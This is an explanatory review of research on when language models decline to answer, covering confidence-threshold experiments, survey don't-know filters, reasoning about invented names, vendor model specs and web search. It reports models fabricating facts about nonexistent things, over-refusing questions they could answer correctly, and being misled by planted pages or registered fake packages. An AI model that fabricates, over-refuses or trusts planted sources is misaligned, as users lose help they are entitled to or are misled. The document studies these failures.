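| The rule as Kalai and colleagues word it | 20% |
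| The rule as a penalty of three points | 24% |
| An instruction to reply "I don't know" below 75%, with the points for each reply | 35% |
| The "I abstain" line, with no rule | 54% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

The two prompts that gave a way to decline but no threshold produced far more abstention than any prompt that gave a threshold but left out the "I abstain" line.

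Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should not answer it when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, the checkpoints made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint did so on 40%. The reversals may be concentrated in one family, since a simpler way of identifying abstentions found reversals on 32% to 54% of questions for the OLMo 3 checkpoints and on at most 2.3% for the others. A fixed estimate of the chance of being right could not produce these reversals, but Moon allows that a stated threshold might itself change how sure a model is.

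Reversals were much rarer with the "I abstain" line, so the flat abstention rate could mean that the models gave low estimates of their chance of being right on nearly every question. OLMo 3 declined almost every question at every threshold, which would be correct if it estimated that chance at below 50% each time. Those estimates would still be poor, because by a recalibrated measure of the checkpoints' own confidence, 46% of the questions were worth answering at t = 0.5, and 71% of those answers were right.

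### When the model is told its chances

A model may fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. Moon removed that difficulty by supplying the probability. The prompt contained the checkpoint's own answer, the chance that it was correct (70%, for example), and the rule, followed by a request to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a model that followed the rule would give the answer at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

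They did better, at 0.182, when the prompt described a quiz without showing an actual question. A concrete question may make the model more likely to answer, although some checkpoints also seem to have weighed their own assessment of the answer against the number they were given. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when they could see their own answers. But the threshold hardly changed how often either model declined ordinary questions, so they could apply the rule to a supplied number without applying it to their own uncertainty.

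Moon also measured how preference tuning changed confidence on multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence, the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of correct choices, rose by 0.093 between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, while accuracy hardly changed. For example, a model that had been right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 65% would now have an average confidence of about 74%. Overconfidence rose in all four families. Most of the rise seems to come from the models' probabilities becoming more extreme, because applying a single correction to each model's probabilities made its calibration about the same before and after preference tuning. Despite the rise in overconfidence, scores for decisions under the stated rule improved in all four families over the same stage.

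### A threshold outside the model

If a model does not apply the threshold itself, other software can apply it. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, then asked it in a fresh conversation whether the answer was correct. Questions with known answers were used to convert the checkpoint's probability of saying "true" into an estimated chance that the answer was right. The software released the answer only if that estimate exceeded t.

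The external threshold forces the share of questions answered to fall as t rises, from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the share stayed between 7% and 9% at all three values. Scores improved less than these shares suggest. When declining earns t points, the external threshold scored 0.067 points per question higher than the "I abstain" line at t = 0.5. The difference was too small to distinguish from zero at 0.75, and it was 0.006 at 0.9.

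Those estimates came from questions of the same kind as the test questions. When Moon based the probability conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the external threshold did worse at t = 0.75 than declining every question. With the datasets swapped, it was too cautious but still did well at t = 0.5. A developer would probably set the threshold using questions about real things, and a conversion that fails on obscure subjects might well fail on invented names too.

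Training gave mixed results too. After Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 17% of questions at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although it should answer fewer at a higher threshold. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. Both versions were fragile. At a threshold of 0.75, the first answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when asked to keep its reply to a few words.

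The finding may not hold for the strongest current models. Moon tested only open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, and in three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more when given its chances.

It also provides no direct evidence about invented subjects. Any constellation a model gives for Bolo-03459 has no chance of being right, so declining is the best reply at any threshold above zero. Invented names can therefore show whether a model declines, but testing whether it adjusts to the stakes requires questions it has some chance of getting right.

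### Other experiments with stakes and instructions

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, which should raise the confidence needed to justify answering from 9% to 99%. Abstention hardly changed, even on a set of very difficult expert questions or when the prompt told models to use their confidence to decide. The models included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Applying the right threshold afterwards to each model's stated confidence greatly reduced the losses. On the expert questions, all ten models still scored below zero at high penalties, so declining every question would have scored better than either the models' own decisions or the threshold applied afterwards.

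That is hard to reconcile with the frontier models' behaviour in the study by Kalai and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used mathematics and science problems, while Kalai and colleagues used questions about short facts, and a model may be more likely to abstain when asked for a date it can't supply than when given a problem it can't solve. The two studies also tested different models.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) that Gemma 3 27B declined more often as the instructed confidence threshold rose and as its own confidence fell, but gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the proper weight. Moon notes that in the same research, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure.

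*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with payoffs on PopQA. Telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of questions answered from 97% to 29% for GPT-5 mini, from almost 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. Making the models guess wherever they had declined showed that GPT-5 mini had withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right and 88% of those it would have got wrong.

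They also told the model how its answers would be scored: 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining. Under these rules, the model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right. Changing the penalty to −100 raises that threshold to 99.4%, yet GPT-5 mini withheld about the same share of its wrong answers, 47% compared with 48%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 points increased the share to 78%. The model should then have declined every question, since a correct answer still earned only 1 point, but it did not. It seems to have used the points as a hint about whether declining was welcome, without calculating which choice would score best.

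Moon found that raising t had little effect on abstention, even though t is the reward for declining to answer. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward matters much more than its size.

Two experiments changed the answer options instead, and models abstained too much in one and too little in the other. Ling, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions. Models chose it often, including on questions they answered correctly when it wasn't there. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from mathematics questions and let models answer "ABSTAIN". Despite a stated penalty and a warning that there might be no valid option, models picked a wrong option on some questions they had originally got right.

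### Abstention lines and survey filters

Moon's "I abstain" line resembles a don't-know filter, because both add a few words that make declining to answer an ordinary reply. Filters cut the share of Americans who gave an opinion on an unknown act from about a third to a tenth, and Moon's line cut the share of questions that models answered from 80% to 9%.

When the subject is real, a "don't know" button and a line added to the prompt can both remove good answers along with bad ones, but neither removes answers at random. In Germany, the button removed far more opinions on the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation than on the Environmental Court, whose name people could interpret. In Moon's experiment, the few answers the checkpoints still gave with the line were right more than 80% of the time, compared with between 35% and 61% when they had to answer everything.

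Moon's questions all had answers, however, so the better comparison is with filters on real issues, which typically raise "don't know" responses by 20 to 25 percentage points. The line's effect was about three times as large, and nothing in the survey evidence resembles Llama 3 8B's near-total abstention.

Unlike a filter, the line also restricts the reply to two forms. Moon could not separate the effect of this restriction from the effect of naming the option. The restriction alone is an unlikely explanation, since asking for a short reply reduced abstention. Permission to say "I don't know" is closer to a survey filter, and it raised abstention from 4% to 55%.

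Even if the effects were the same size, their causes could differ. A person may take a side because an interviewer is waiting and "I don't know" feels like a failure, and a filter makes that reply acceptable. No one has shown that models feel such embarrassment. Fine-tuning has taught them to follow instructions about format, and the line supplies the exact words of one permitted reply, which may make those words more probable whatever the model knows. Mentioning the word is not enough, though, because the rule already contained "abstain" and produced only 20% abstention. Models may also have learned something like the human habit from text written by people, including reading a question for hints about which answers are welcome.

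The cause is unsettled for people as well, because the response times in Germany did not show why the "don't know" button worked.

Researchers can test the explanations more directly in models. If the line makes a model more likely to act on a feeling of unfamiliarity, or whatever in the model corresponds to one, the extra refusals should mostly involve names that the model's internal signals mark as unknown. If the line mainly makes a refusal phrase more likely, refusals should also rise for subjects the model knows well. The accuracy of the remaining answers in Moon's experiment favours the first explanation, and the "Unknown" option on true-or-false questions favours the second, but neither experiment included made-up names.

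## What honest calibration requires when the thing may not exist

A model that places the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius could be wrong in two ways. A real star of that name might lie in another constellation, or there might be no such star. The model's confidence should therefore combine two estimates:

P(correct) = P(exists) × P(correct given that it exists)

In the formula, any constellation is a wrong answer if the star does not exist. Suppose the model would be 90% sure of "Scorpius" if the star were real, but there is only a 20% chance that it is real. The answer then has an 18% chance of being right (0.2 × 0.9). Of the 82% chance of error, 80 percentage points come from the star not existing and only 2 from picking the wrong constellation. A reply such as "I think it's in Scorpius, but it might be in Libra" expresses doubt only about the constellation and omits the much larger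 chance that the star does not exist.

A model could be 90% sure that a star exists but only 20% sure of its constellation if it does, or 20% sure that it exists and 90% sure of the constellation. Either way, it should give its answer an 18% chance of being correct. Under a single correctness threshold, the model would decline in both cases, but the users need different help. The user should look up the star's position if it probably exists, and check where the name came from if it probably doesn't.

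A model also needs a basis for the 90%. Some star names include the constellation, such as "Alpha Centauri", so a model could infer the constellation with fairly high confidence without having read about the star. "Bolo-03459" contains no such clue. If all 88 constellations are equally likely, a guess has about a 1.1% chance of being right if the star exists, and about 0.2% after accounting for the chance that it doesn't. A model that is usually right about famous stars might give its usual confidence here too, and a calibration test on famous stars would not reveal the problem.

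Whether something exists can also depend on which world the question is about. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that has read a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This is true in the real world but contradicts the passage. They want researchers to specify a "reference world" and judge each claim true, false or unknown relative to it. For Bolo-03459, the reference world would normally be the actual sky, but a novelist inventing a star may want the model to choose a constellation for it.

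### "I don't know of it" and "it does not exist"

"I don't know of that star" describes the model, while "that star does not exist" describes the sky. How far the one supports the other depends on three numbers. Let π be the share of the names users ask about that are real, h the chance that the model recognises a real name, and f the chance that it falsely recognises an invented one. (h and f correspond to H and F in the overclaiming technique.) Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an unrecognised thing exists:

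P(exists | not recognised) = π(1 − h) / [π(1 − h) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model recognises 80% of real names (h = 0.8) and 10% of invented ones (f = 0.1), and users ask 1,000 questions. If 95% of the names are real, the model fails to recognise 190 of the 950 real names and 45 of the 50 invented ones, so about 81% of the 235 unrecognised names are real. If half of the names are real, it fails to recognise 100 real names and 450 invented ones, so only about 18% of the unrecognised names are real.

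In both cases, the model's failure to recognise a name multiplies the odds that the thing is real by the same factor, (1 − h)/(1 − f), or about 0.22. But those odds start at 19 to 1 for the first group of users and 1 to 1 for the second.

In the first group, "I don't know of it" would be true for all 235 unrecognised names, while "it does not exist" would be false for 190 of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply about Michael Batkin was roughly "I can find no record of that person". Even that goes a little too far for a model answering from memory, because it suggests that the model searched records.

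Tests can encourage the stronger claim, "it does not exist". In some tests every name is invented, and in others half are, such as those that pair each real title with an invented one. On a half-and-half test with these values of h and f, the claim is right for 82% of the names the model doesn't recognise. If a developer tunes a model to make this claim and users ask mostly about real things, the claim will be wrong for 81% of the names it doesn't recognise. This is a prediction from assumed numbers, not a measured effect, but it gives developers a reason to include plenty of obscure real names in both training and testing.

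The danger is greatest for recent things, because the model's training data contains little or nothing about them. The table shows how the result changes with h when f is 0.1.

| Names asked about | Real names (π) | Real names recognised (h) | Chance that an unrecognised name is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mix | 95% | 80% | 81% |
| Test with half invented names | 50% | 80% | 18% |
| Things newer than the training data | 95% | 10% | 95% |
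| A category the model knows almost completely | 95% | 99% | 17% |

In the third row, the model claims to recognise new things no more often than invented ones, so its failure to recognise a name is no evidence about whether the thing exists. In the last row, the same failure is strong evidence that it doesn't. For example, a model trained on thousands of texts about each planet in the solar system can reasonably reply that there is no planet called Norlandia.

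A model rarely has the value of π for the person using it. A nurse reading a name off a medicine box is almost certainly asking about a real drug. A programmer who copied a package name from another model's reply is much more likely to be asking about something invented. A model could use such clues or reply with a question about where the user saw the name.

### Calibrating an opinion

Calibration compares confidence with how often answers are right, so it can't apply directly to an opinion like "I would repeal the Public Affairs Act". Some parts of that reply can still be checked.

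An opinion on the Public Affairs Act implies that the act exists, and researchers can calibrate a model's confidence in its existence as they would for any other factual claim. A model that thinks there is a 20% chance the act exists should not offer an unqualified opinion on it, even if the opinion would be sensible for a real law.

Researchers can also test whether the opinion stays the same when the question is reworded. They could ask in one conversation whether the act should be repealed and in another whether it should stay in force. A model that answers yes both times is agreeing with the question and has no view to report. If it favours repeal under nine of ten neutral wordings, "I lean towards repeal" is a fair description of its answers. But consistent answers do not show that the opinion is about a real act, since a model may infer the same meaning from an invented title every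 time.

A model that infers what an unfamiliar act does from its name should say so. People make the same inference, but a survey records only which side they took. A model can state its assumption, for example, "If this act does what its title suggests, I would support it." The user can then correct a wrong assumption, such as that the Monetary Control Act was about inflation.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to frame an opinion as inherently subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. That is reasonable for a real law, where people disagree about values. If the act is invented, however, "this is only my view, but I would repeal it" presents the judgement as subjective but still implies that the act exists. The Model Spec also allows models to explain their interpretation and assumptions when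 answering subjective questions, and they should state any doubt about the act's existence there.

### Answers that begin with "if"

A conditional answer gives the user something that a refusal would withhold. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, imagines a question about the outcome of negotiations between two countries. The model knows that talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but not how they ended. It could reply in four ways:

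- "I don't have information about the outcome" is true but leaves out what the model knows.
- A report of an agreement that cut tariffs by 15% is a fabrication.
- "They were negotiating a trade agreement, but I don't know the outcome" is true and uses what the model knows.
- "I'm not certain about any aspects of these negotiations" is false, because the model does know some things about them.

Karpowicz argues that each reply sacrifices something, and objects to the third only because users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. That seems minor compared with an invented tariff cut. He also proves that no way of combining a model's knowledge can satisfy four ideal requirements at once, including truthful reporting and giving the best answer the knowledge supports. But the result holds only under certain conditions, such as when parts of the model compete over a fact they all contain, and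 he does not claim that every question forces a model to fabricate an answer.

A name that a model doesn't recognise may still reveal what kind of thing it refers to. If 81% of unrecognised names are real, a model that only replies "I don't know of it" will often miss a chance to help. A user who has slightly misremembered an act's title may recognise the right act from the model's guess at what it does.

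The arguments against conditional answers include the risk that users may forget the "if" and that software may drop it when copying an answer into a form. People usually chose to look up trivia answers that were hedged, which is somewhat reassuring about users, but this evidence doesn't cover software.

Conditional claims are also hard to check. Liu and colleagues exclude statements such as "X is likely true" from their definition of hallucination unless the model gives a figure that can be checked, such as 70%. A model that learned to add "if it exists" to every answer could make up as much as before and seldom be marked wrong.

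One remedy is to score conditional answers like bets that are called off when the condition fails. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 100 conditional answers and 60 of the subjects turn out to be real, about 54 of those 60 answers should be right, and the other 40 don't count. Researchers would also have to score the model's estimates of whether each of the 100 subjects exists. Otherwise, describing invented things in detail wouldn't lower the model's score.

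The most serious objection to conditional answers is that adding "if it exists" doesn't supply missing evidence. "If Bolo-03459 exists, it is in Scorpius" is as unfounded as the original answer, because nothing about the name points to Scorpius. But the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" does suggest a skin reaction to a drug, which a model could reasonably offer as a guess. Conditional answers are worth giving when they follow from the name or from something else the model knows, and the model makes clear which of these it is relying on.

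### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 Model Spec ranked replies from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI told models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. The Model Spec listed gaps in knowledge, outdated information, and questions with no definite answer among the causes of uncertainty.

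The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should decline, because it doesn't show how much better one reply is than the next. Suppose, with made-up values, that a plain correct answer is worth 1, a hedged correct answer 0.8, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a plain wrong answer −1. Declining is then best when the chance of being right is below about 38%, hedging is best between 38% and 71%, and a plain answer is best above that. The answer about Bolo-03459 has an 18% chance of being right, so the model should decline. But if a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.1 instead, a hedged "Scorpius" scores slightly better than declining. Treating hedged mistakes as nearly harmless can therefore justify many hedged guesses about invented things.

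In a stricter example from OpenAI, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", a code that a computer can calculate from the word but that a model is unlikely to have memorised. In the approved reply, the model admits uncertainty and recommends a tool that can calculate the code. OpenAI treats a wrong code as a violation even if the model introduces it with "I believe", and as a worse violation if it doesn't. By the same reasoning, a model should not offer a hedged birth date for a chemist it has never heard of.

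OpenAI also told models to express uncertainty in ordinary language by default and give percentages only when asked. Models can still express the two parts of confidence separately in ordinary language, by saying either "I don't recognise this star, so please check the name" or "I know the star, but I'm not sure of its constellation."

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", which questions about invented things contain, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on October 29, 2026, built around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful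 about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also lets the model take a side when asked. This makes it more important for the model to check that the act in question exists. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 ranking is probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants.

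Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, introduced in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training, but that Claude may not always live up to it. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. In it, Anthropic also commits to being open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions, for instance in system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Rules are easier to turn into tests. A researcher can check one reply about an invented drug against OpenAI's ranking, but would need many replies to judge whether a model is honest by character.

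Neither company claims that its models fully follow its document. OpenAI measured Spec compliance rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with improvements in honesty and transparency. These rates cover the whole Spec, including rules on dangerous requests, so they don't measure how often the models reply honestly about invented names.

### What a web search can settle

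Searching the web helps most with recent things. A drug approved last month may be missing from a model's training data but have a page on the regulator's website. OpenAI's 2025 Spec gives the example of a question about Paraguay's population. In the approved reply, the model searches for a current estimate. Giving a figure from memory counts as a violation because it is probably out of date.

Failing to find something in a search is also better evidence that it does not exist than failing to recognise it. Suppose that searching raises the chance of recognising or finding a real thing from 80% to 99%, while f stays at 10%. If 95% of the names are real, a thing the model does not recognise still has an 81% chance of existing, but that chance falls to 17% if a search also finds nothing.

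The 99% would be far too high for a village festival, a small supplier or a hospital's internal procedure. These may have no web page, or none that a search engine can reach, so failing to find them is weak evidence that they don't exist. A failed search is much stronger evidence when it covers a complete official register. If a model searches the official record of federal laws for the Public Affairs Act and doesn't find it, the model can say more than "I don't know of it", provided it states where it looked.

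Planted pages cause the opposite problem. Anyone can publish a page about an invented illness or company, which raises f, the share of invented things that a search finds pages about. Suppose half of the things asked about are real, and a search finds pages about 99% of those. If it also finds pages about 10% of the invented ones, a thing with a page has a 91% chance of being real. If it finds pages about 60% of them, that chance falls to 62%. If someone has planted pages about every invented thing, finding a page is practically no evidence that the thing exists.

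A planted page may be malicious, but it might also be a joke, a published list of test names, or text that another model fabricated. Ten pages that copy one another are no better evidence than one, so a model should look for independent sources instead of counting results. Software packages are harder still to check because an attacker can register an invented name. A search will then correctly show that the package exists, but not whether it does what it was recommended for or is safe to install.

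A model must also use what it finds. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia and describes it as lying above New York on the east coast. The model retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but it still answers "Freedstadt" and adds that two million people live in Freedonia. Liu and colleagues judge the capital false but the population unknown, since nobody has specified a population for the fictional country. Both claims would mislead someone who thought Freedonia was real, so a test of false acceptance should probably count both as errors.

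Their example assumes that retrieved documents override the user's statements and the model's memory. That rule would have prevented the mistake about Freedonia, but it would also make the model repeat a lie from a planted page. Karpowicz similarly distinguishes support from truth. Software can, under some conditions, check whether an answer stays within the evidence provided, but a supported answer can still be false. People have to decide which sources count as evidence. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, models should not follow instructions found in web pages by default. This protects against hidden commands but not against a plausible entry about a drug that doesn't exist.

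### The cost of over-refusal

A developer can reduce fabrication by making a model treat fewer names as familiar. Suppose this lowers h from 0.8 to 0.6 and f from 0.1 to 0.02, and that the model declines whenever it does not recognise a name. The effect on 1,000 questions depends on how many of the names are invented.

| Names that are real | Extra refusals about real things | Fabrications avoided about invented things |
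|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 40 |

The change looks sensible on a test where half the names are invented, since it adds 2.5 refusals about real things for each fabrication it prevents. Among users who ask mostly about real things, it adds nearly 48 such refusals for each fabrication prevented.

These figures overstate the loss, because the model barely recognises the real things it now declines to discuss and would have been wrong about some of them. If it would have been right about half of the 190, the stricter setting loses 95 correct answers and prevents 99 wrong ones, only four of them about invented things. Whether a stricter setting is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how accurate the model is about obscure real things, which a test that uses only invented names can't measure.

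The right level of caution also depends on the subject. Giving up 95 correct answers to avoid 99 wrong ones is worthwhile if the questions are about drug doses, but not if they are about the plots of old films and the user can easily check the answers. A developer could set different levels of caution for different subjects, though the model would then have to recognise which subject an unfamiliar name belongs to.

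Refusing too much can be dishonest as well as unhelpful, as when a reply in Karpowicz's example denies any knowledge of the negotiations. In one case in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it is ibuprofen, and approves a reply that says the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine.

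If the user then types the name of a drug approved last month, a model without web access may have nothing more to offer. Answering "I don't know that drug, so please ask your pharmacist" would still be honest and point the user to someone who can help, whereas "There is no such drug" might lead the user to stop taking it.
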